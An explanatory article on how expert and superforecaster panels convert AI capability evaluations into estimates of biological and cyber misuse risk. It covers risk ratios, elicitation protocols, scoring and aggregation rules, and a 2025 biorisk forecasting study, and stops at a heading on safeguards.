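# Asking experts and forecasters to estimate AI misuse risk from evaluation results

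## What does it mean to condition a risk estimate on an evaluation result?

AI developers and government institutes run tests, called evaluations, to find out whether new language models have abilities that a criminal or a terrorist could misuse. In one, a model answers questions about virology experiments; in another, it tries to break into a practice computer that the testers have set up. Each evaluation produces a score that describes the model but doesn't give a probability of harm. Someone who must decide whether to release the model, or how much to spend on safeguards, needs to know how likely people are to be harmed and how much the model adds to that likelihood.

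Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, called model capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". They noted that no cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring models) linked a given score to a concrete threat, such as a model that can run a ransomware attack by itself. Biology has the same problem. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a chain of steps from a person's harmful intention, through acquiring materials and laboratory skill, to releasing a pathogen. A model that supplies information helps mostly with the early steps. Their conclusions about 2024 models are out of date, but this point applies to any model. The inference gap is the distance between what a test measures and what it implies for harm in the world.

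One way to estimate risk from an evaluation result is to ask people for their judgement. Researchers ask a panel how likely a certain harm is, and then how likely it would be if a model reached a certain test result. A structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people is called an elicitation, and the test result the panellists must assume is called the condition.

These panels usually include domain experts, in fields such as virology, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where participants put probabilities on future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The experts in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run the main biorisk panels,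 included faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. The institute chose its superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments. Experts on such a panel may therefore have no scored forecasting record, while superforecasters may lack laboratory experience.

### What a condition can name

The simplest condition is a benchmark score. Cyber studies usually use Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, the contestant must find a weakness in a purpose-built system and retrieve a secret string. The benchmark also gives the time the fastest human team needed for each task, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, which helps security specialists who know little about AI understand what a result means. Murray and colleagues used the times for this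 purpose when they named one Cybench task, told their experts to assume it was the hardest a model could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed in creating malware.

A percentage score can mislead on its own, and comparing it with human experts' scores makes it easier to interpret. The standard example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed to test practical help with troubleshooting virology experiments, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). A model's score of 40% would mean little to someone who did not know how practising virologists do on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore based its condition on human performance, asking its panel to assume that a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on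 the test.

Even if a model beats every virologist on the VCT, the result shows only that it can answer questions well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that benchmarks of this type cover factual knowledge and short digital tasks. Such tests leave out manual skill and cannot show whether a beginner could get the expert answer out of the model and act on it.

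Trials with human participants address that objection. They measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI model. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, which early work did not always include. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to a biological attack. Without a comparison group, the exercise could not show whether a search engine would have helped them as much. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, then randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, scored the plans they wrote, and found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus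 frontier models, and counted how many in each group completed a series of standard procedures over eight weeks.

A trial like that measures something closer to the harm than any benchmark does, so its result is an attractive condition for a risk estimate. In the main scenario of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) supposes that a randomised trial finds AI help enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus, and that a panel of experts also judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. But the participants in such a trial are volunteers with a stocked laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone, so it cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or how many of them the police would stop. Experts or forecasters still have to estimate both numbers.

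### The two estimates and their ratio

The baseline estimate is the probability a panellist gives before assuming any condition. The conditional estimate is the probability she gives on the assumption that the condition holds. Divide the conditional estimate by the baseline and the result is the risk ratio. With H for the harm and E for the evaluation result:

risk ratio = P(H | E) / P(H)

Suppose a panellist puts the chance of a certain kind of attack in 2028 at 0.2%, then raises it to 0.6% when asked to assume that a model has matched a team of specialists on a relevant test. Her risk ratio is 3, but a reader who sees only that ratio, or only the 0.6%, will get the wrong idea. In a real example, Righetti's own estimate of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% in his scenario, a risk ratio of nearly 7.

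The baseline in the example already contains the panellist's expectations about AI. If she thinks the condition has a 20% chance of coming true, then her 0.2% must be a weighted average of the two ways things could go:

0.2% = 0.2 × 0.6% + 0.8 × P(H | not E)

That leaves 0.1% for the world in which no model reaches the result. By the same arithmetic, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the probability of the condition. If that probability is 20%, the ratio can be at most 5. Someone who thinks the condition 90% likely cannot consistently give a ratio above about 1.1, however dangerous she believes such a model to be. A small risk ratio can therefore come from a panellist who thinks the test irrelevant, or from one who was already alarmed and had included the expected result in her baseline. Distinguishing these cases requires both the panellist's baseline and her probability for the condition.

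This holds only if the baseline is a forecast of the world as the panellist expects it to be, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute asks for it. Other studies use a baseline with little or no AI. Murray and colleagues gave their cyber experts a starting figure of 25%, the chance that the criminal group develops its malware without a language model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this a general rule, recommending that risk first be estimated with little or no use of AI, and that "key risk indicators", such as benchmark results, then be chosen to condition the estimates on. A ratio measured from that baseline covers everything AI adds, including what today's models already add, while one measured from a forecast covers only the departure from what the panellist expected. The ratios also have different limits, since a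 probability of 25% can at most quadruple, while a yearly risk of a fraction of a percent can grow a hundredfold. Comparing risk ratios from the two designs therefore can't show whether biology or hacking is more sensitive to AI.

A risk estimate conditional on an evaluation result should also account for whatever else is likely to be true if that result occurs. A panellist who assumes that a model matches the best virologists at troubleshooting will presumably also assume that it is good at much else, that rival developers are close behind, and perhaps that AI progress has been faster than she thought. These assumptions legitimately affect her estimate, so it does not measure what troubleshooting skill alone contributes to the risk. The estimate also depends on the dates specified. The Forecasting Research Institute specified that the evaluation took place in the first quarter of 2026 and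 asked about an epidemic in 2028, which leaves about two years for a capability to spread and for defenders to respond. A careful panellist should give a different number if either date changes.

### Supposing a result and learning one

So far, researchers have asked for risk estimates conditional on hypothetical evaluation results. Murray and colleagues, for example, asked experts to imagine a model that could solve a Cybench task that had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours. The published tests available to the experts showed models reliably solving tasks of about half an hour. Using hypothetical results lets researchers map in advance how estimates would respond to a range of scores, but it relies on experts to predict their own reactions.

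Organisers can also show a panel an actual result. The panellists then give a revised baseline, because their estimates do not depend on an assumed result. Parry, Williams and colleagues used both approaches with the same 65 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They told the forecasters the outcome of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and asked again about the risk of a large outbreak. They also asked them to imagine various outcomes of a repeat trial with newer models. The actual result lowered the median estimate a little, while a hypothetical result in which models helped a great deal raised it.

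When panellists estimate risk after seeing an actual result, their answers depend on both the result and what they expected beforehand. The same finding will lower the estimate of someone who expected the model to do better and raise the estimate of someone who expected it to do worse. When panellists estimate risk for a hypothetical result, they commit to an answer in advance, which can be checked if that result later occurs.

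Readers who consult the trial itself may misread the term "risk ratio." Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79 for their main outcome, using the term in its ordinary medical-statistics sense. The figure is the success rate of the novices who had models divided by the success rate of those who did not. It compares two groups of people in a laboratory and is unrelated to anyone's estimate of the risk of an epidemic.

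### Why ask people at all

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Bioterrorist attacks, as Righetti notes, have been very rare, and the AI harms that worry people most have no precedent to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues likewise find little data on harm traceable to AI systems. They make one exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk.

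The limit is loose, though. Suppose that a fifty-year record contains no event of the kind in question. The probability of such a record would be about 86% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and still more than one in five if it were 3% a year. We therefore can't tell from the record which of these risks is the true one, and a regulator would treat them very differently. Nearly all of the record also comes from before capable language models existed, so we couldn't learn from it how they change the risk even if it were much longer.

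Severe reactor accidents are also too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting past cases, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. Murray and colleagues cite this practice as a success and as the precedent for their own work. The analogy is imperfect because attackers, unlike reactors, can choose when to act and look for weak points. Righetti acknowledges a long dispute over whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism, with many specialists preferring to mix numbers with qualitative argument. He points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism who reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

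The main argument for numerical estimates is that they are easier to refute than verbal ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that a forecast that AI will "significantly" raise cyber losses is very hard to refute, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise is clearly wrong if losses stay flat. This argument works well for cyber damage, which occurs every year. It is much weaker for an epidemic with a yearly chance of a few in a thousand, because a year without one is almost no evidence against the estimate. Murray and colleagues themselves regard heavy reliance on elicitation as temporary, until evaluations and uplift studies can inform risk models more directly.

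The practice is recent. It grew partly out of forecasting tournaments on catastrophic risk, especially the one the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with superforecasters and experts. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and used professional forecasters alongside them. According to Murray and colleagues, those forecasters predicted what models would become able to do, but they predicted the effect on society only indirectly, by estimating how likely AI was to feature among the top concerns in a public opinion poll. Anyone can check such a forecast against the poll's results, though the poll measures public concern rather than harm. The biorisk panels of 2025 asked about deaths instead, which made their forecasts harder to check.

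## How is a panel questioned, and how are its answers combined?

The people who run an elicitation influence its result by choosing the panel, wording the question, supplying the reading and, once the answers are in, picking the rule that combines several dozen of them into one figure. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed the evidence behind these choices and found much of it thin. They call a procedure structured only if it draws on more than one expert, avoids free-for-all discussion, and asks questions whose answers someone could in principle check. They also prefer an analyst and a facilitator who have no stake in the decision that the estimates will inform.

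### Choosing the panel

Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with how well a person judges uncertain facts. They advise organisers to recruit people who vary in subject knowledge, experience, age and gender, as a proxy for variety in how people think.

Simulations and experiments suggest that a panel of five to twelve people is enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one odd answer can dominate, and beyond twelve each extra person adds little. The biorisk panels are much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, according to its memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

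A larger panel makes sense for rare events, where panellists' estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If an organiser drew five people at random from such a group, their median would fall outside that two-hundredfold range about one time in five. The median of a panel of 46 would almost never do so.

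Adding people to a panel helps less if they all come from the same professional circle. The institute recruited laboratory faculty, think-tank researchers, and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. The attendees had presumably gone to the workshops because they already thought the subject important. Of the institute's experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

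### Writing the outcome and the condition

A question about the future needs an outcome that an outsider can later confirm or rule out. The institute's 2025 panel estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Parry and colleagues used a slightly wider outcome, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Both have a threshold and a year, but whether an epidemic was human-caused is harder to settle because scientists can argue for years over its origin. The organisers therefore need to name in advance who will decide and by when.

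Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as well as attacks as "human-caused", which affects the risk ratio. Suppose a panellist's baseline of 0.3% consists of 0.15% for accidents and 0.15% for deliberate release, and the condition triples the deliberate part but leaves accidents unchanged. Her conditional estimate is then 0.15% + 0.45% = 0.6%, a risk ratio of 2. The ratio for deliberate release alone is 3, so reading the 2 as the effect of AI on bioterrorism would understate that effect by a third.

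The condition needs equally careful wording. The institute's summaries of its 2025 study describe it both as an evaluation performed in the first quarter of 2026 and as results achieved in that quarter. If testers merely perform the evaluation then, the model may have had the ability for a year already, and criminals may have had that long to use it. If a model first achieves the result then, criminals' time to use the ability begins in 2026.

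"The model can solve this task" is also ambiguous. Some of the cyber experts who worked with Murray and colleagues wondered whether it meant solving the task once or every time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues later defined it in their general method to mean that the model solves this task and easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails on anything harder.

Panellists then receive background material, such as historical frequencies, incident reports and accounts of similar cases. This gives people from different fields the same facts to start from, but any mistake in the material reaches everybody, and panellists can anchor on the figures in it. Domain experts who rarely think in probabilities may also need training. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give theirs forecasting advice and short calibration exercises, and bring superforecasters into the discussion to question the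 experts' reasons. Fatigue limits how much a panel can do. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions is reasonable for one day, while the institute's 2025 panel had thirteen capability scenarios to consider, as well as the questions about safeguards.

### Ranges, quantiles and honest answers

A panellist can answer with one number or with a range. A range is more informative and is usually written as quantiles, which are values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. For example, a panellist asked what share of novices will finish a laboratory task might give 2%, 10% and 30% as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This means she sees a 5% chance that the share is under 2%, a 50% chance that it is under 10%, and a 5% chance that it is over 30%.

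If organisers score these answers once the result is in, a panellist might try to protect herself with an absurdly wide range. A proper scoring rule takes away the incentive, because she gets the best score she can expect by writing what she believes. One such rule is the quantile score, also known as the pinball loss, in which a lower score is better. Let q be her answer for the quantile at level t (so t = 0.95 for the 95th percentile) and x the result:

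penalty = t × (x − q), if x is at or above q

penalty = (1 − t) × (q − x), if x is below q

If her 95th percentile is 30, a result of 20 gives her a penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, and a result of 40 gives her a penalty of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points. Suppose she considers writing 31 instead, to be safe. This adds 0.05 points to her penalty if the result is below 30, which she believes is 95% likely, and removes about 0.95 points if the result is above 30, which she believes is 5% likely. The expected increase and decrease are both about 0.0475 points, so she gains nothing. Raising a number that is already above her real 95th percentile increases her expected penalty, and raising one that is below it reduces her expected penalty, so the penalty she expects is smallest when she answers honestly.

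Parry and colleagues used the S-score, a scoring rule for quantile forecasts, to rank their respondents on twelve questions whose answers had become known. They could not use it for the epidemic, because that is a yes-or-no event for which each panellist gives a single probability instead of quantiles.

Scoring rules for single probabilities barely work on rare events. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0. After a year without an epidemic, a panellist who said 0.3% scores 0.000009 and one who said 3% scores 0.0009, so both scores are nearly perfect even though the estimates differ tenfold.

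Some organisers ask for a range around a single probability. In the IDEA protocol, each panellist gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. If the range is for a frequency, such as the share of many attacks that succeed, someone could in principle check it by counting, but this is impossible for the probability of a one-off event.

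Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the bounds, because looking for reasons to go higher and lower may improve the best guess, but they would calculate with the best guess alone. They admit that the expected improvement is a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition". In Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their record, the recommendation is not to ask for bounds on such events at all.

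### From the first estimate to the second

In nearly all structured procedures, panellists write a first estimate before they know what anyone else thinks. The later steps differ between protocols.

In the Delphi method, the panellists never need to meet. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a typical study. Each expert reads a briefing, then sends in estimates with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the panel agrees and disagrees, and of the outliers' reasons. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are finished. Three rounds usually take three to four months, which is a long time given how quickly AI models change.

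The method assumes that anonymity stops famous or senior panellists from swaying the rest, and that people who change their answers do so because of the reasons in the summary. The procedure does not guarantee the second. A panellist may move towards the group simply because she dislikes being the outlier, and the organisers will see the answers converge either way.

The follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues had a similar feedback step. Forecasters saw the real trial result and each other's predictions at the same time, and the range of the middle half of their outbreak estimates then narrowed notably. The narrowing can't be attributed to the result or the other predictions alone, and it doesn't show that the new estimates are more accurate.

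The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in which the panellists talk to each other. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organisers recruit a varied group, and each member investigates the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate. The analysts combine these estimates and show everyone the results. A facilitator then leads a discussion, each member privately gives a second estimate, and the analysts combine the second estimates into the final answer. Murray and colleagues followed these steps in their cyber workshop.

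An IDEA group does not have to agree, unlike a Delphi panel that continues until the answers converge. Its members use the discussion to clarify wording, share evidence and test arguments, on the assumption that any remaining disagreement is real and should be reflected in the final number. Under SHELF, another established protocol, organisers instead ask the group to agree on one distribution.

Some evidence suggests that the IDEA steps help. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups, had them estimate 14 future events there, and waited for the events to happen. They concluded that the protocol improved the quality of the judgements and was practical to run remotely.

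That is a real test because the outcomes came in after the forecasts, though it depended on events that could be checked before the research project ended. It doesn't show that IDEA beats the alternatives. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols with each other, so an organiser chooses between them mostly on cost and convenience.

### Weighting experts by their record

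Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every panellist equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a set of calibration questions, which they answer along with the questions of interest. The calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts do not know the true answers, but the analysts know them or soon will.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the two scores behind the weights. Statistical accuracy measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges about as often as it should. If she gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, they divide the possible answers into four intervals, and over many questions the truth should land in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, write p for these expected shares and s for the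 shares that actually occurred. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck:

statistical accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s / p))

The sum runs over the four intervals, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true value falls in the four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, and her score is about 0.68. The second gives ranges that are much too narrow. The true value falls in his four intervals 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so it is outside his 90% range on six of the ten questions, and his score is about 0.002.

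The other score, information, is higher for more concentrated distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if her statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off that the analysts choose to optimise the combined result. Information varies far less between experts than accuracy does, so the second expert can't make up for his accuracy score of 0.002 by giving very narrow distributions.

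The method assumes that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the questions of interest. There is good evidence that experts do differ in skill. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, covered 49 studies with 530 experts and tested whether the differences were due to luck by repeatedly shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels did not look like the shuffled ones, as they would have if the differences were luck.

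It is harder to show whether the weights improve the final answer, because the true answers to the questions of interest seldom become known. Researchers instead hold back some calibration questions, compute weights from the rest, and test the weighted panel on the held-back ones. On this test, weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined in 2017, and in 42 of the 49 in the later paper.

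The measure used in both counts multiplies accuracy by information. The weighted panels scored higher on it because their answers were narrower, and so more informative. On statistical accuracy alone, the equally weighted panels did slightly better in the 49 studies, averaging 0.54 against 0.43, where a perfect assessor would average 0.5. Cooke, who devised the method, is an author of all three papers, and earlier checks by other researchers had mixed results.

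These results don't fully carry over to AI misuse panels. Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and the hardest part here is finding suitable calibration questions. An organiser could ask how novices will do in a laboratory trial or what a new model will score on a benchmark, as Parry and colleagues did when they ranked their forecasters. But a panellist who predicts laboratory results well may have no special insight into attackers' intentions or police work, and weighting the panel on those questions would give her more influence over its estimates of both.

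### One number from five answers

Most AI misuse studies count panellists equally, but researchers must still choose how to combine the answers. For example, five panellists might put the yearly probability of some attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%.

The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The arithmetic mean is the sum, 6.41%, divided by five, or about 1.28%. For the geometric mean of odds, turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the five together and take the fifth root. The result is odds of about 0.00276, which is a probability of about 0.28%. So the same five answers support a headline of 0.3% or a headline more than four times as high. The rules also react differently when one panellist changes her mind:

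| Rule | The five answers | Highest rises from 5% to 20% | Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.28% | 4.28% | 1.28% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.28% | 0.38% | 0.11% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried panellist, whose 5% accounts for 78% of the total. There is still a good argument for using it. If each of the five is equally likely to have the right model of the world, the probability of the attack is the arithmetic mean, and a government that wants to know the expected number of deaths should use it. For an attack that kills 100,000 people, the mean implies about 1,280 expected deaths a year and the median 300. Murray, Barrett and colleagues combine their experts' answers in a similar way. Their simulation picks one expert at random for each run, uses that expert's answers throughout, and pools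 the runs.

"Equally likely to be right" is a strong claim about the person who wrote 5%. She may have information that the others lack, or she may have typed a small-sounding number without thinking about how much smaller 0.05% is. In a panel of five, the mean is the same in both cases, and her answer determines the headline figure.

The geometric mean of odds treats tenfold differences upwards and downwards about equally, which suits estimates that range over several orders of magnitude. If every panellist receives the same evidence and multiplies her odds by the same factor, the combined odds also change by that factor, which is not true of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates, however. A single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero, and one panellist writing 0.0001% instead of 0.01% can more than halve the result, although she probably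 has no evidence that could distinguish the two.

The median is the sensible headline figure for a rare event because a careless answer at either end hardly moves it. But it is a poor basis for a decision by itself, since it would be the same if the two highest answers had both been 50%. A study that reports the median should also report the mean and quartiles, or better still every answer, so that readers who care about expected losses can see how much of the estimated risk comes from a worried minority.

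Averaging panellists' quantiles can also give a misleading result. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi imagine one expert whose 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's but lies where neither expects the answer to be. Analysts avoid this by averaging the probabilities that the experts assign to each value, which here gives a wide distribution with most of the probability near its two ends.

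Averaging experts' medians reduces accuracy even for a reader who wants only a single best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians produced errors about 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted combined distribution.

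### Ratios of medians and medians of ratios

The choice of summary matters again when analysts compare baseline and conditional estimates. Suppose three panellists answer as follows:

| Panellist | Baseline | Conditional | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 |
| B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 |
| C | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2 |

Two of the three panellists think the evaluation result at least doubles the risk, and the median of the three individual ratios is 2. But the median baseline and the median conditional estimate are both 0.3%, so the ratio of the group medians is 1, which would lead a reader to conclude that the result makes no difference. This happens because panellist B gives the middle estimate both times, and B's estimate doesn't change.

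Other summaries give different results. The ratio of the arithmetic means is about 4.1, nearly all of it due to panellist C. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage here that analysts get the same odds ratio, about 2.2, whether they combine the estimates before or after dividing.

These ratios measure different things, so none of them is the true one. The median of the individual ratios shows how strongly a typical panellist reacts to the evaluation result. The ratio of the means shows how much expected harm rises for someone who gives every panellist's estimate equal weight, so it is the one to use for comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit.

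The Forecasting Research Institute highlights two group medians. The experts' baseline is 0.3%, and it rises fivefold to 1.5% if a model matches the best virology team. The institute's summary attributes both numbers to "the median expert", which makes them sound like one person's answers. The middle expert may differ between the two lists, so the medians don't show how much a typical expert raised their own estimate.

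## How much did biorisk estimates rise under hypothetical evaluation results?

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% comes from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Its thirteen authors include Bridget Williams, the first author, Luca Righetti, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first drew attention to superforecasters. The institute calls it the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons. According to the forum post *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the institute released the paper as a pre-print, before peer review.

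### The panel and its question

TIME, which saw the results early, reported that the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. The panellists were therefore predicting the effects of future models from their experience with the models available that winter.

Some experts reported knowledge of both biosecurity and laboratory biology, while 24% reported knowing only biosecurity and 17% only laboratory work. More than three-quarters had a doctorate. Almost half had studied a branch of biology, and about a quarter had studied medicine. They can judge how hard it is to make a virus, but the estimate also depends on how many people want to start an epidemic and how many of them the police catch. None of the institute's listed recruitment channels would reliably supply specialists in terrorism or policing.

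All 68 panellists, experts and superforecasters, estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The baseline depends heavily on the death toll specified. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts estimated a 50% chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 13% a year, more than forty times the 2025 panel's baseline of 0.3%. Much of the gap presumably comes from the difference in questions, because Lugar's survey would have counted a small chemical attack and the 2025 one would not.

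### What the panellists had to assume

Thirteen scenarios followed the baseline, each with a different ability that language models might have shown by the first quarter of 2026. In the scenario the institute reports first, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. This is a high bar, since individual virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Another scenario involves strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

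The panellists also had to assume effects on people, which no question-and-answer test can measure. They supposed that AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and then 50%. One panellist may picture these non-experts as volunteers in a trial with a stocked laboratory, while another pictures the general public. Half of the general public is far more people, so the two panellists could give very different answers without disagreeing about AI or biology.

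The risk estimates depend on the assumed date as well as the ability. Most of the experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. To assume one of them in early 2026, they had to imagine AI progress running at least four years ahead of their own forecasts, so their answers would include the effect of everything else that such rapid progress implies.

Her low expectations do make a fivefold rise coherent, since it is only possible if she gives the condition a probability of 20% or less. If she gives it a 5% chance of happening by early 2026, her baseline of 0.3% is a weighted average of 1.5% if it happens and about 0.24% if it doesn't. Her baseline is then close to her forecast for 2028 if no model matches the best virologists by early 2026, but SecureBio found within months of the survey that one already had.

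The thirteen answers also can't be multiplied together. If two abilities each raise the risk fivefold, a model with both doesn't raise it 25-fold. A model that troubleshoots as well as the best virologists will probably also write good long-form answers, so a panellist who assumes the first ability has already allowed for much of the second.

### The size of the rise

The main estimates of the median expert were these:

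| What the experts assumed | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 | Multiple of the baseline | Expected deaths if each epidemic kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1 | 300 |
| A model matches the top virology team on the VCT | 1.5% | 5 | 1,500 |
| AI has enabled 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 | 1,250 |
| The same influenza ability, with safeguards on models and on nucleic acid orders | 0.4% | 1.3 | 400 |

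The expected deaths in the table are a lower limit, because 100,000 is the smallest toll that counts. Righetti's central assumption for an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 2.5 million deaths. With that toll, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 30,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,200 in the table. The panel answered a yes-or-no question about crossing a threshold, so its answers don't show which figure is more accurate.

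TIME ran the result under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", and its article compared the new risk with the risk a year earlier. The experts had instead compared two estimates for 2028, the risk they expected and the risk if a test gave a surprising result. The ratio can be read as a rise over time only if someone shows that AI has now reached that result and the experts then stand by their conditional estimates.

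Several of the other abilities also raised the median to 1.5%. These quite different abilities may be equally informative about the risk of an epidemic, or the panellists may have taken each scenario as the same general news, that AI had become very good at biology, and given the number they associate with being worried. A control scenario could help to separate these explanations. A panel could also be asked to assume that a model was outstanding at something with no bearing on biology, such as chess. If its estimate rose almost as much, the ratio for the VCT would mostly reflect a general reaction to AI progress.

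The order of the two largest estimates is also odd. The experts' median was higher for the VCT scenario than for the one in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The VCT tests only whether a model gives good advice about laboratory work, whereas in the other scenario people have already done that work successfully.

The study gives little reason to think that one of these two conditions is more alarming than the other. A panellist could defend the order of the estimates, because a model that matches the best virologists might help trained scientists as well as beginners, while the influenza scenario mentions only beginners. But chance is a simpler explanation. If all 46 experts answered, the median is halfway between the 23rd and 24th answers in order of size, so answers of 1% and 1.5% from those two people would give 1.25%. A slightly different answer from either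 of them could have closed the gap between the conditions.

### Why a much larger number of capable people raises the risk only fourfold

A fourfold rise looks small if half of non-experts can make influenza virus. In a model of attacks by lone individuals and very small groups, Righetti assumes that, before any new AI help, about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering could synthesise a virus in a laboratory. If that share rose to 50%, fifty times as many people in that group could do it.

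His model shows one way the risk can rise by so much less. It multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. In his scenario of a 10-point gain among science and engineering graduates, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, partly because he assumes newly capable people are much less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

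The institute's panel also considered a wider outcome, since its baseline includes epidemics caused by states or organised groups, which AI help for beginners would hardly change. The eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave a median estimate of 0.1% for lone attackers. If lone attackers account for that much of the panel's 0.3% baseline and for the whole rise to 1.25%, the risk from them goes from 0.1% to 1.05%, about tenfold. Righetti's reviewers, who assumed the smaller gain of 10 percentage points, went from 0.1% to 0.6%.

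So the two exercises roughly agree, even though the institute asked for one overall judgement and Righetti built his estimate up from parts. The comparison is loose, since he counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because Righetti is an author of the institute's study and the institute helped him run a forecasting survey for his own.

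### What the safeguards assume

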